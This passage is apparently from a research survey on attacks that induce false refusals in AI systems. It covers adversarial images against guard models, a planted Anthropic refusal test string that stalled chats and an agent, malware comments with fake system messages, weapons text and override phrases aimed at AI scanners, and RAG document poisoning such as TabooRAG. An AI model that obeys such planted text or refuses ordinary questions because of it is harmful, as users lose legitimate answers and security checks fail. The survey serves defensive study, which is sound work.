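The strongest recent evidence on deliberate false positives concerns images. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to the pixels of ordinary photographs so that guard models would classify them as unsafe. If an attacker posted such a picture online, anyone who downloaded it and uploaded it to an image editor or chatbot that used the targeted filter could have their request blocked.

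The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask about the picture. An earlier method, which optimizes the image against a fixed list of questions, made Llama Guard 3 Vision block 96.5 percent of requests when tested with those questions, but 68.7 percent with new ones. Shi and colleagues therefore added a second goal: moving the filter's internal representation of the photograph towards those of many unsafe images, so that the picture itself seems unsafe whatever the question. The attack succeeded 38 percent of the time with one unsafe reference image and 85 percent with 100.

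Across four guard models and two sets of photographs, the attack succeeded on 76 to 86 percent of new, realistic questions. The false-positive rate on the unaltered photographs was close to zero, partly because the researchers had discarded photographs that Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged and rewritten any question that caused a block. This makes the attack's effect easy to see, but a real service would start with a higher false-positive rate. Common image processing weakened the attack only a little. Against a weaker version of the attack, JPEG compression lowered the success rate from 78.4 to 71.2 percent, and smoothing, the most effective of the three treatments, lowered it to 61.4 percent.

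Shi and colleagues could also choose which violation the filter reported. By using only violent images as references, they got Llama Guard 3 Vision to label harmless photographs as violent crime in 80.6 percent of cases. A service that suspends accounts for repeated violations might then suspend the user as well as block the request. As with text strings, the topic that gets blocked depends on what carries the attack, so someone who wanted to obstruct questions about a particular building or product could alter photographs of it.

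Pictures made for one guard model worked on another only 0.7 to 3.7 percent of the time, and making them requires the model's weights. Shi and colleagues see the poor transfer as convenient for a company that wants to disrupt a competitor without harming its own service. But the attack is greatly limited, because the attacker has to know which filter the competitor uses, and that filter's weights have to be open or leaked.

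These experiments are also a better test of whether reasoning protects a filter. One of the four models, ShieldVLM, reasons about the image and the text before it gives a verdict. It resisted the attack best, but the attack still succeeded against it 76 to 77 percent of the time. With text, reasoning may help against accidental false positives. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard model, Arbiter, wrongly flagged 4.8 percent of harmless prompts that contained harmful-sounding words. But an attacker can also make a reasoning filter run for too long. *From Shield to Target* points out that if the operator sets a time limit and blocks whatever the filter has not cleared by then, legitimate users lose access, so an attack on computing time becomes an induced abstention.

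## Planted text that stops AI tools: a test string and malware comments

In 2026 people stopped AI tools without the search program and many test queries needed to create an optimized string. Some copied a test string from Anthropic's documentation into web pages and files. Malware authors added passages about nuclear or biological weapons to their code, apparently hoping that an AI scanner would refuse to analyse it.

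### A test string that anyone could copy

When one of Anthropic's classifiers stops a reply, the developer's program receives a label but no refusal message. The developer has to write code to handle this case and test it, preferably without sending Claude a dangerous request. Anthropic therefore published a fixed string in its documentation that triggered this kind of refusal. *The Refusal String Attack*, a blog post by clawtom, an AI agent that the string later stopped, compares the string to EICAR, a harmless file that antivirus programs flag by design so that users can check that their scanner works.

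The string also worked when Claude read it in a web page or a file, and in January 2026 people began planting it there. The blogger Aphyr added it to every page of a blog to discourage LLM-generated spam. When Aphyr asked Claude about one of the pages, the chat paused with a notice that Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged it. The string was less reliable on web pages than in a direct prompt. Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one, so Aphyr expected the change to take a few days to work. In Aphyr's tests, Claude also ignored the string in page headers and ordinary paragraphs, and stopped only when the page's markup labeled it as code.

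In *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Frichette put the string in a file, and Claude stopped when it read it. Frichette warns that support tickets, log files, group chats and document collections could also contain the string, because applications often copy text from these sources into a prompt. The documentation includes a second string for testing how programs handle hidden reasoning, but it did not work reliably in Frichette's tests.

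Frichette blamed developers who fed Claude untrusted text without safeguards, and said Claude had no vulnerability. But Anthropic also bears some responsibility, because it could have put the test switch in a separate field of the request. That would have worked just as well for developers, and no web page could have set it.

### Why one copy kept a conversation stopped

An LLM keeps no memory between requests, so the application resends the conversation history each time, including any pages and files the model has opened. If the model opens a web page containing the string in the third turn, the fourth request will also include that page, and the classifier will stop the reply even if the user's new question is harmless. The same happens with every later request until the application removes the page from the history or the user starts a new conversation.

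A person in a chat window can easily start over. But if a scheduled agent reloads its saved history at each run, reading the string once can stop every later run.

This seems to have happened to TomWikiAssist, an agent built on Claude that wrote and edited Wikipedia articles. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteer reviewers flagged its writing on 6 March 2026, and the agent then disclosed on its user page that an AI operated the account. Wikipedia prohibits using AI to generate articles from scratch. An administrator blocked the account, and another editor twice posted Anthropic's string on its talk page, according to clawtom's *The Interrogation* (2026), another of the agent's posts.

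According to the agent's blog, a scheduled program kept opening the talk page, and each time the session ended without an error message. The logs showed violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested that the agent's behaviour was the problem, so the first attempted fix was to remove its Wikipedia assignment. The sessions still failed, probably because the saved history already contained the string. Finding the cause took twelve hours.

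Gizmodo, by contrast, reported that the string did not work on the agent. The two accounts may describe different sessions, since the agent evidently wrote blog posts afterwards. The details, including the twelve hours, come from the agent's own post, and an LLM's account of its own past is weak evidence. But the failure it describes is consistent with Anthropic's documentation.

Aphyr wanted less spam, and the Wikipedia editor was dealing with a bot that had broken the site's rules, so neither was a typical attacker. But anyone can edit a talk page, including people with worse motives.

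### How developers removed the problem

The agent's owner changed its code to replace the string before it could reach the model, and cleared the saved history. The agent also submitted a filter to NanoClaw, the software it ran on. The filter replaces the string with a harmless placeholder in web search results and downloaded pages. OpenClaw, another program for running agents, also has code that scrubs the string. Such a filter has to run after the last step that changes the text, because a tool that unpacks an archive or decodes a file could otherwise restore the string after the check.

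According to Frichette, Anthropic had changed Claude by May 2026 so that the string no longer caused refusals. The change should not have let any harmful requests through, because the string was only a test.

Frichette also describes how a customer of a shared service could put the string in their own sessions to stop an automated compliance checker built on Claude before it finds anything. Malware authors would also benefit from a checker that gives no answer.

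### Malware with text for AI scanners

Security teams increasingly use LLMs for triage, the first sorting of suspicious files. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a survey for the security company Cisco Talos, explains how malware authors exploit this. A program extracts readable text from a file and passes it to a model with the analyst's question. The model may then treat a sentence from the file as an instruction.

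The survey covers 84 samples from four malware families, which Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, opens with a comment telling AI tools that the script is harmless and needs no analysis. The comment has no effect when the script runs. Over the 15 months after someone first uploaded FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, Talos found the identical comment in nine other scripts from at least four actors. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one evasion text to an instructor who trains people to simulate attacks. The text appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in the wild. Because copying a comment takes no effort, its spread is poor evidence that it works.

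Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes another early sample, which contained an order to disregard all previous instructions. FRUITSHELL's author wanted AI tools to wrongly judge the malware harmless, but in 2026 some malware authors tried to stop the tools from giving any verdict.

In June, Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* reported 23 malicious package versions on PyPI, the public collection from which Python programmers install code. The security company had reported 37 others the weekend before. The malware searched programmers' computers for passwords, access tokens and other secrets. In the file that stole them, the malicious code came after a long comment containing fake system instructions and text meant to violate AI companies' policies. Schneier (2026) writes in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage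 AI Analysis* that the text was about nuclear and biological weapons. Socket's researchers think a scanner that feeds the start of a file to an LLM without marking it as untrusted might refuse, become confused or reach a verdict before getting to the malicious code.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a backdoor for Macs that someone uploaded to VirusTotal on 22 May, and links it with high confidence to North Korea. The backdoor contains a 3.5-kilobyte block of 38 fake "system" messages about an expired token, a lack of memory, a full disk, repeated failures and security flaws. The block imitates the markers that a triage program might use to separate its own instructions from a file's contents, so a model may treat the messages as the program's own.

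A model that treats the messages in macOS.Gaslight as real may end its analysis as though its session had broken down. This would be an abstention rather than a safety refusal, since the messages do not depend on a forbidden subject. SentinelLABS also mentions that leaked code from Shai-Hulud, malware from the same broad campaign as the June packages, contained Anthropic's test string. The string was meant to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from analysing the malware.

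In August the security company ESET announced a simpler attempt, which it named GuardBreaker. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* describes a script from UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that usually targets transport and energy organizations. A comment in the script asks for help making a nuclear weapon. The script was meant to install MATCHBOIL, a program that delivers further malware. ESET's longer account in September, *GuardBreaker* (2026), says the group used the script against a target in Ukraine. ESET takes the comment as a sign that the attackers expected the target's defences to include AI. In other recent attacks, the group also checked whether established analysis tools, such as Wireshark, were running.

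ESET lists other ways to keep a model from finishing its work. One package contains a stock chatbot phrase repeated tens of thousands of times before the malicious script, apparently to fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Attackers could also present code as confidential material, or steer an AI agent towards an action that needs human approval and exploit the delay.

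### Attempts and demonstrated effects

| Planted text | Intended effect | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test string in web pages and files | Stop Claude | Chats and agent sessions stopped |
| The same string in leaked Shai-Hulud code | Stop Claude Code from analysing the malware | None |
| Order to ignore instructions in the 2025 sample | Influence an AI's analysis | Failed against some LLMs in Check Point Research's tests |
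| Comment in the June packages | Cause a refusal or confusion | None |
| 38 fake messages in macOS.Gaslight | Make an AI abort or refuse the analysis | None |
| GuardBreaker comment | Cause a refusal | None |
| Texts in the Fetterman survey | Influence automated analysis | The best techniques helped the attacker in about 35% of test runs |

Claude is the only named product in the table shown to have stopped, and the string that stopped it was designed to do so. Socket, SentinelLABS and ESET explain what the malware authors were trying to do, but none of them names a scanner that missed malware as a result.

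Two details in their reports are poor evidence of whether the planted text works. On 23 June, VirusTotal's static engines still did not detect the macOS.Gaslight sample, but these engines mostly look for patterns in a file's code, so messages written for an LLM are unlikely to have been the reason. Socket's AI scanner identified one of the June packages as malicious, but that package did not include the file with the planted comment.

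The best evidence of an effect is the 35 percent figure in Fetterman's survey. It applies only to the most successful techniques and counts every result that favoured the attacker, including any false verdict of "harmless", so it cannot serve as an attack success rate for refusals alone. Even so, a short comment that helps the attacker in a third of cases would be worth adding if it had no drawbacks. Fetterman points out that the text has to be readable, which gives defenders something to find.

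A refusal during malware analysis also does not prove that planted text caused it. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused many malware-analysis requests even when nobody was trying to cause refusals. To measure GuardBreaker's effect, researchers would need to submit the same script with and without the comment. ESET describes the comment's purpose but does not report such a comparison.

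### When no answer counts as a clean result

A refusal lets malware through only if the scanner's builders mistakenly planned for just two results, malicious and clean, and a refusal counts as clean by default. For example, a program might ask an LLM about each file and block the file only if the reply contains the word "malicious". A reply that declines to discuss nuclear weapons does not contain that word, so the program lets the file through. A program that looks for a list of warnings has the same flaw if it treats an empty reply as an empty list.

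The cost of this mistake is easy to calculate. Let *d* be the share of malware that the model detects when it answers, and let *r* be the share of malware files on which planted text makes it refuse. If refusals count as clean, the scanner detects

(1 − r)d.

If each refused file instead goes to a second check that detects a share *e* of malware, the total becomes

(1 − r)d + re.

With the invented values *d* = 0.95, *r* = 0.3 and *e* = 0.9, the first design detects 66.5 percent of malware and the second detects 93.5 percent. If the second check is better than the model (*e* > *d*), the planted text raises the malware's chance of detection.

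ESET's advice follows the same reasoning. As ITmedia (2026) summarizes it in Japanese, companies should know which material their AI tool inspects, where the tool sits in the decision process and what happens when it refuses or fails to finish. A missing answer should trigger further checks, and no single LLM should be able to declare code safe on its own. A scanner therefore needs a third result, "unresolved", which it should assign to a refusal until another check settles the matter.

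Further checks take time, which can also help an attacker. Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can't help with that*, warns that refusals can slow or halt an investigation, and that waiting for a person may give intruders time to finish. An operator can hold the file back until it is reviewed, but an attacker could then use planted text to delay legitimate software. An attacker could also overload the reviewers. If a scanner handles 10,000 files a day and refuses 1 percent of them, people must review 100. Another 2,000 harmless files with planted text, refused 30 percent of the time, would add 600.

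Automated second checks reduce this burden. Cisco Talos advises companies to measure their refusal rates and says one option is to send refused prompts to a local model without the usual restrictions. A passage about weapons should be less likely to make that model refuse, but the model might still obey a planted instruction to call the file harmless. Running the original model again with more reasoning is not a dependable alternative. Bianco reports that when Talos tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work, higher settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked responses.

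### Fixed strings and forbidden subjects

Anthropic's test string worked by exact match, so its effect did not depend on how a model interpreted the surrounding text. This made it reliable for an attacker but also easy to remove. A filter can delete the exact characters without losing anything useful, and changing them to evade the filter should also disable the trigger. The string worked only on Claude, so, as Frichette notes, an attacker could also use a refusal to learn which company's model a service was using.

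A trigger that works by meaning has no fixed form, so an attacker can reword or translate a request about nuclear weapons to evade a list of known comments. Such a trigger may also affect models from several companies, since most developers train their models to refuse these requests. But it is less reliable than a fixed test string, because the result depends on the model, its current safety settings and how the scanner presents the file. The optimized strings that researchers found for guard models also vary in form, but they transfer unevenly to other models.

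Developers also cannot retire a forbidden subject as a trigger for refusals, the way Anthropic retired its test string. If a guard model ignored every request for weapons inside a code comment, users would have an obvious place to hide real requests.

Fetterman argues that text aimed at AI analysis is always detectable because it has to be in plain language. This is true of the text itself, but a detector must also recognize the text's purpose, which is harder when the wording is new. For now, defenders benefit because attackers tend to copy existing wording. CAIRN, an open-source framework from Talos, searches file metadata for such text without running or downloading the malware. Scripts also have no ordinary reason to contain a request for help with a nuclear weapon, so a comment meant to protect the malware can draw attention to it.

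### Handling hostile text in a sample

SentinelLABS advises builders of AI triage tools to treat sample contents as hostile input and to be ready to keep some of them out of the model entirely. Plate (2023) deleted comments before the model read the code, an early way to reduce exposure to planted instructions. This would remove the texts in the June packages and GuardBreaker, but it would not help with macOS.Gaslight, whose messages are data inside a compiled program. Analysts should keep the original file because the deleted text is evidence about the attacker.

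Marking a file's contents as data may stop a model from obeying instructions in the file, but a guard model that screens the whole input for dangerous subjects can still block the request. Fetterman's main recommendation is to treat text in a sample as evidence and never as instruction, which is therefore more useful against FRUITSHELL than against GuardBreaker. For attacks like GuardBreaker, the operator has to remove the passage first or use a model whose filters allow security work. Bianco wants security teams to set such limits themselves and to be able to lift particular safeguards temporarily when authorized. However, an intruder who gained control of the tool could do the same.

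Detectors that do not use an LLM are the most dependable backup. Socket lists several that still work on the June packages, including rules that match known patterns, measurements of how random a file's contents look, and rules about what a program does when it runs. Text about weapons cannot make any of these refuse. Juraj Janosik, who leads ESET's AI work, told Help Net Security that some additional layers of detection may be cheaper, easier to set up and more reliable than trying to solve every problem with complex AI models.

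## Documents that block answers to chosen questions

An attacker can block answers to chosen questions by planting a document in the collection that a RAG system searches. The document reaches the model only when someone asks a question similar to it, so the system can fail to answer one question and still answer the rest. A string in a prompt template, by contrast, affects every question that passes through the template.

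### How search selects the question

To choose documents, a RAG system compares embeddings. It embeds the question and fetches the *k* documents whose embeddings are closest (five in most experiments). Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, state two conditions for a successful attack. Let K be the collection, d the blocking document, R the search and G the model. The attack on a question q succeeds if

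d ∈ R(q, K ∪ {d}) and G(q, R(q, K ∪ {d})) is a refusal.

The attack works only if the system fetches the blocking document and the model then declines to answer. The attack success rate is therefore the share of questions for which the system fetches the document, multiplied by the share of those on which the model declines. Li and colleagues count "I don't know" as a refusal, so the rate covers abstention in general.

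Most attackers build the document from two pieces, one to get it fetched and one to block the answer. The first piece is often just a copy of the target question, because the system fetches documents that resemble the question. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, found that their test systems fetched over 97 percent of such documents for the intended question and none of them for any other test question. However, they drew the questions at random from large general datasets, so few were probably close in subject. The result therefore does not show whether the documents would also be fetched for other questions on the same topic.

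### Jamming

In a 2025 USENIX Security paper, Shafran and colleagues call their attack jamming. They suggest a business owner might use it to keep bad reviews out of AI-generated summaries, or an employee might use it to hide customer complaints. A missing answer attracts less suspicion than a false one because there is nothing to fact-check and LLMs often decline questions anyway.

The researchers tried three ways to write the blocking part. The simplest was an instruction to ignore the other documents and give a fixed refusal. They also asked another LLM to write a text that would block the answer. Their main method was an automated search that starts with 50 exclamation marks. In each round, the program picks one position at random and tries 32 replacement tokens. It puts each resulting version in the collection and asks the RAG system the target question. It then keeps the version that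 produces the answer closest in meaning to the refusal the attacker wants.

The experiments covered six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and used 100 questions from each of two datasets. Natural Questions (NQ) comes with 2.6 million Wikipedia documents and MS MARCO with 8.8 million web documents. Optimized documents blocked 28 to 73 percent of the questions that the systems had answered before the attack. The plain instruction did better on NQ with one of the two search models. There, it blocked 73 to 87 percent of questions when the aim was to make the system say it lacked information, compared with 34 to 67 percent for the optimized text. However, the plain instruction works only if the model obeys instructions found in a document, and developers increasingly train models not to. Texts written by another LLM usually blocked the fewest questions.

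Optimizing a document took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 questions to the live system, and the attacker had to keep editing the document throughout. Documents optimized for one model also worked poorly on others. They blocked at most 19 percent of questions when moved between the six models, and at most 13 percent on larger models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5. Optimizing directly against GPT-4o blocked only one question in ten.

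### One text for many questions

*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes MutedRAG, an attack that requires neither the search nor any queries to the target system. Its documents join the target question to a request for help with something plainly harmful, and add wording that draws the model's attention to that request. If the model treats the request as the user's own, it refuses and leaves the real question unanswered.

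Suo and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The attack blocked 65 to 97 percent of questions on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. It blocked 25 to 69 percent on NQ and 25 to 65 percent on MS MARCO. The attack worked least often against GPT-4 on NQ and MS MARCO, but GPT-4 still refused to answer 79 percent of the HotpotQA questions.

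HotpotQA is an unusually easy target. The test systems retrieved all of the planted texts for it, about 95 percent of those for NQ, and 81 percent of those for MS MARCO. When the planted text was retrieved, all eight models also declined more often on HotpotQA than on the other two datasets. Without any attack, the systems failed to answer 43 percent of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 13 percent for each of the others. The researchers excluded those questions, as the clean condition requires.

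An attacker who knows which search model the system uses can try to block several questions with one text. Suo and colleagues grouped similar questions and, for each group, optimized the opening of one text to match them. How many questions a text can reach depends heavily on the dataset, although the abstract presents this reach as a general strength of the attack. The published rates imply that each text reached about five questions on HotpotQA, 1.4 on NQ and one on MS MARCO.

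Other attacks aim at a whole subject. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) distinguishes attacks on a list of known questions from attacks on any question that contains a trigger. In *Phantom* (2024), a single document makes a system refuse whenever a chosen word appears in the question. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) tests a detector on documents of this kind that target questions mentioning the iPhone. A company could use such documents to block answers about a competitor's product, or a political group could use them to block answers about a candidate. But according to Shafran and colleagues, the attacker in *Phantom* must know both the search model and the LLM, which rules out many real systems. *UniC-RAG* (2025) reports that a few jointly optimized texts can corrupt the answers to a large and varied set of questions.

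### Making a harmless question look risky

Li and colleagues designed an attack, TabooRAG, that uses documents written like encyclopedia entries or legal notices. The documents describe the subject of the question as dangerous or restricted, and they contain no optimized string or instruction. In one example, the question is which brands of tea are safe. The document reports investigations into contaminated tea and suggests that lists of safe brands have misled people. A model that treats this as true may refuse to name a brand on the grounds that doing so would be irresponsible. Other documents give discrimination or legal restrictions, such as privacy rules, as the reason for caution.

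The attacker prepares each document on a substitute RAG system and never queries the real one. An LLM writes several competing documents, some that answer the question and some that are only related to it. It then drafts a blocking document. A program checks that fewer than three competitors rank above the draft, and then that the substitute model declines to answer the question. If either check fails, the LLM tries again with a record of what went wrong.

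The program also keeps a library of approaches that have worked, indexed by the topic and purpose of the question. On NQ, the library raised the success rate against GPT-5.2 from 46.3 to 76.3 percent. Preparing a document took nine LLM calls on average, compared with 3,913 when Li and colleagues ran the jamming attack. TabooRAG leaves no probing questions in the target's logs.

### How the older attacks have aged

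Li and colleagues compared TabooRAG with five earlier attacks on nine models. One of the five, WDoS, plants a false safety warning that includes an instruction to refuse. The researchers adapted two others, PoisonedRAG and AuthChain, to produce refusals instead of wrong answers. Every attack used one document per question except PoisonedRAG, which used five. The filter, Meta's injection detector Prompt-Guard, screened each new document before the system added it to the collection. The table gives percentages for NQ.

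| Attack | Llama-3-8B, no filter | Llama-3-8B, filter | GPT-5.2, no filter | GPT-5.2, filter | Documents fetched (GPT-5.2, no filter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | 63.7 | 5.8 | 21.5 | 5.0 | 96.3 |
| MutedRAG | 74.8 | 12.2 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 94.4 |
| WDoS | 40.8 | 6.8 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 36.1 |
| AuthChain | 37.4 | 32.7 | 26.1 | 21.5 | 77.8 |
| PoisonedRAG | 45.6 | 40.1 | 42.8 | 28.7 | 89.1 |
| TabooRAG | 61.6 | 60.5 | 76.3 | 73.1 | 82.4 |

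Jamming and MutedRAG are less effective against newer models. The system with GPT-5.2 fetched almost all of their documents, but the model mostly ignored them. Jamming did poorly even though it was the only attack that could optimize against the target itself. On NQ, the system fetched WDoS documents for only about a third of the questions, but when it did, GPT-5.2 declined to answer about 70 percent of the time. On HotpotQA, where the system fetched every WDoS document, the attack blocked 82 to 99 percent of questions across the nine models and beat TabooRAG on eight of them. So newer models do not reliably ignore planted instructions, at least when the instructions come with a safety warning about the question.

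The filter cut WDoS's success rate to at most 10 percent on every model and dataset. It had little effect on TabooRAG, whose documents contain no instructions for the filter to detect. The next table shows TabooRAG's success rates in percent, without and then with the filter.

| Target model | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.6 / 60.5 | 53.0 / 52.9 | 61.3 / 60.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 69.6 / 66.1 | 50.3 / 49.7 | 62.4 / 50.5 |
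| Gemma-3-12B | 63.8 / 62.0 | 53.3 / 52.6 | 68.3 / 63.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.1 / 62.3 | 46.0 / 45.2 | 64.5 / 56.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.2 / 62.8 | 56.4 / 55.7 | 80.0 / 68.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 69.3 / 67.0 | 65.5 / 64.1 | 77.6 / 69.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.2 / 80.7 | 65.0 / 63.8 | 86.3 / 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4 / 60.0 | 59.6 / 58.9 | 61.1 / 51.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3 / 73.1 | 68.5 / 67.8 | 94.5 / 76.0 |

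With the filter on, TabooRAG averaged 62.1 percent, while the best rival in each case averaged 37.1 percent.

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 have the highest rates in the table, but GPT-5.2 wrote the documents and DeepSeek-V3.2 was the substitute model used to test them. When Qwen3-32B wrote the documents instead, the rate on NQ fell from 76.3 to 60.2 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 81.2 to 62.4 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2, close to the other models' rates. The attack therefore works about equally well on small and large models. The nine models tested do not include any Claude or Gemini model.

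The percentages for GPT-5.2 also cover only the questions that the system answered before the attack. They imply that it answered only about 108 of the 200 questions sampled from NQ and 65 of the 200 from HotpotQA. A commercial product with better search would presumably abstain less often before an attack.

### Why the documents carry over

Li and colleagues attribute TabooRAG's success on unfamiliar models to *alignment homogeneity*, the overlap in what different companies train their models to refuse. Most models decline requests that threaten physical harm, promote prejudice or break rules such as those on privacy. If a document makes a question appear to fall into one of these categories, several models may all refuse to answer it.

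The transfer results fit this explanation. The researchers prepared documents for NQ on each of the nine models and tried them on the other eight. Success ranged from 42 to 85 percent, compared with a maximum of 19 percent for jamming. They also checked whether the same documents tended to block the same models. In 330 cases where the system had fetched the document, one common factor accounted for 36.6 percent of the variation after they adjusted for each model's overall success rate. Chance would rarely produce more than about 15 percent. Results from other model families also helped to predict whether a given model would decline, with a score of 0.80 compared with 0.5 for guessing.

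But some documents may be more convincing than others, and a convincing document would block many models even if their refusal rules differed. Li and colleagues controlled for the words in the questions and documents, but that does not rule out this explanation. Also testing models that have had no safety training would be a better check, because they should be much harder to block if shared refusal rules are the cause.

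The prompts in the main tests told models to say "I don't know" if the documents did not contain the answer. Li and colleagues removed that instruction in 212 cases where an attacked model had said this, and in 206 of them the model then refused explicitly. An operator who counts only safety refusals could therefore miss most of such an attack, because the prompt makes the refusals look like missing knowledge. The researchers also tested a prompt template that stressed safety. They suggest that this can strengthen the attack, but its success on NQ rose for four models and fell for five, so extra caution in the prompt does not seem to have a consistent effect.

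Shafran and colleagues made a similar argument about jamming, reporting that models with higher safety scores were easier to jam. Their main comparison is weak evidence because it covers only three models, one of which was a different variant from the one they attacked.

### Contaminated documents without an optimized attack

Harmful text in a document collection can cause refusals even if nobody has tuned it for that purpose. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) introduces a benchmark called RAGRefuse to measure this. Each of its 2,970 test cases combines a harmless or harmful question with three, five or seven passages. The harmful passages come from existing datasets of dangerous answers, and the researchers arranged them among harmless passages in 15 fixed patterns.

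Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4 percent of the harmless questions, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7 percent. Llama seldom refused when all the passages were harmless, and it refused more often as the number of harmful passages increased. It was most sensitive on chemistry, followed by medicine and law, and least on cybersecurity and miscellaneous subjects. The same contamination would therefore raise the refusal rates in an abstention profile much more for some subjects than for others.

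The 53.4 percent figure probably overstates the rate in a real system. Some of the patterns consist entirely of harmful passages, which a search for a harmless question would rarely return. The prompt also limited the model to the supplied passages, so some of the apparent safety refusals may have occurred because those passages lacked the information needed to answer.

Maskey and colleagues also tested a remedy for operators who control the model's weights. They computed the direction in the model's activations from harmless questions it wrongly refused to those it answered, then added that direction while the model generated a reply. False refusals fell to 4.3 percent for Llama and to zero for Qwen. They used part of the test set to choose the strength of this adjustment, so the results may be worse on new data. Their main results cover only harmless questions, so they do not show whether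 the adjusted models would still refuse harmful ones.

Given these findings, intent is hard to judge. A forum where users discuss poisons could cause the same abstentions as an attack, so an operator would need to check who added the passages and when.

### What an attacker needs in practice

All these attacks require write access to the collection. This is realistic for systems that draw on Wikipedia, Reddit, reviews or customer feedback, but much less so for a company's internal manuals. However, the researchers placed their documents in copies of public datasets, where no moderator could remove them. The test systems also ranked documents by their text alone. A service that considers a source's reputation might never fetch a page by an unknown author. *Phantom* came closest to a field test by demonstrating refusals in NVIDIA's ChatRTX application.

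The attack needs a separate document for each question, which limits its reach. An assistant might normally decline 5 percent of vaccine questions. To raise that to 45 percent with documents that work 76 percent of the time, an attacker would have to cover about 55 percent of the questions the assistant normally answers. That may be feasible if most people ask the same few questions, but otherwise it could take hundreds of documents. An attacker who wants to hide one fact about one company needs far fewer.

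The attacker must also predict how people will phrase the question. Shafran and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the exact wording, which is plausible for standard questionnaires. When they reworded the questions, the system still fetched most of the attacker's documents, but the share of questions blocked fell to between 2 and 16 percent. TabooRAG is less sensitive to wording. When Li and colleagues had an LLM rephrase each question before the search, its success rate against GPT-5.2 hardly changed on NQ and HotpotQA, but fell from 68.5 to 43.8 percent on MS MARCO.

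TabooRAG usually blocked answers even when the model also received documents containing the correct answer. A planted document could work simply by pushing the correct source out of the top five, so Li and colleagues tested the attacks after adding every document known to contain the answer. On GPT-5.2, PoisonedRAG's success on NQ fell from 42.8 to 3.7 percent, which suggests that its five documents had mostly displaced the useful ones. Jamming fell from 21.5 to 10.2 percent, while TabooRAG stayed at 77.8 percent. Across the other models, TabooRAG's success ranged from 53 to 78 percent.

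TabooRAG can evidently block answers to ordinary questions, not just those already close to a safety boundary. GPT-5.2 classified 508 of the 600 test questions as far from any risk. MS MARCO had the most borderline questions, many of them about health, yet TabooRAG's blocking rates there were mostly its lowest.

### Which defences helped

Jamming is fairly easy to stop. Jamming documents had an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for ordinary documents, so a filter for improbable text would catch most of them. Rewording the user's question also helped and did little overall harm. About 5 to 14 percent of reworded questions no longer got an answer that the original wording had produced, while 6 to 10 percent got one that it had not. Fetching ten documents instead of five lowered the attack's success rate from 66 to 51 percent on one model and from 39 to 26 percent on another.

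Training a model to ignore instructions in documents gave mixed results. One such method, SecAlign, cut the jamming rate to between 5 and 20 percent in a test on 20 questions. With StruQ, a related method, plain instructions worked less often on two of three models, but optimized documents usually worked more often.

Perplexity also exposes MutedRAG, because the harmful request fits badly with the question before it. Three other defences failed on HotpotQA. Rewording the questions raised the attack's success rate slightly, from 94.7 to 97.1 percent, and fetching more documents also made the attack more effective. Removing exact duplicates had no effect because each planted text begins with a different question.

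None of these methods works consistently against TabooRAG, whose documents have about the same perplexity as ordinary ones. The table shows TabooRAG's success rate against GPT-5.2, in percent.

| Defence | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 68.5 | 94.5 |
| Reword the question | 74.1 | 43.8 | 95.4 |
| Run Prompt-Guard on every fetched document | 76.9 | 71.2 | 83.1 |
| Remove documents with low relevance | 71.3 | 66.7 | 78.5 |
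| Have an LLM check whether the documents justify the refusal | 75.9 | 66.0 | 93.8 |
| Screen new documents for plausibility | 75.0 | 64.7 | 92.3 |
| Screen new documents with a fake-news classifier | 53.7 | 67.3 | 76.9 |

The check on refusals failed because the LLM that ran it was given the same blocking document and accepted its reason for caution. Running Prompt-Guard on every fetched document sometimes helped the attacker, probably because it removed useful documents and left the planted one. The fake-news classifier did best on NQ, but its threshold also rejects about one legitimate passage in 20.

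Changes to the search affected TabooRAG's success rate as much as some of the defences did. Adding keyword search raised it on all three datasets. Adding a second model to reorder the results lowered it on HotpotQA from 94.5 percent to 70.8 or 75.4 percent, depending on the model, but both models raised it on NQ. An operator would therefore have to test their own setup.

In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 works and found 42 attacks that begin by poisoning the collection, but only four defences that act mainly at that stage. They recommend checking where documents come from and how answers change across many questions, because fluent planted text no longer looks abnormal. They also note that few evaluations treat loss of answers as a main concern. Such evaluations would also need to cover milder effects, such as the evasive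 answers studied in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026).

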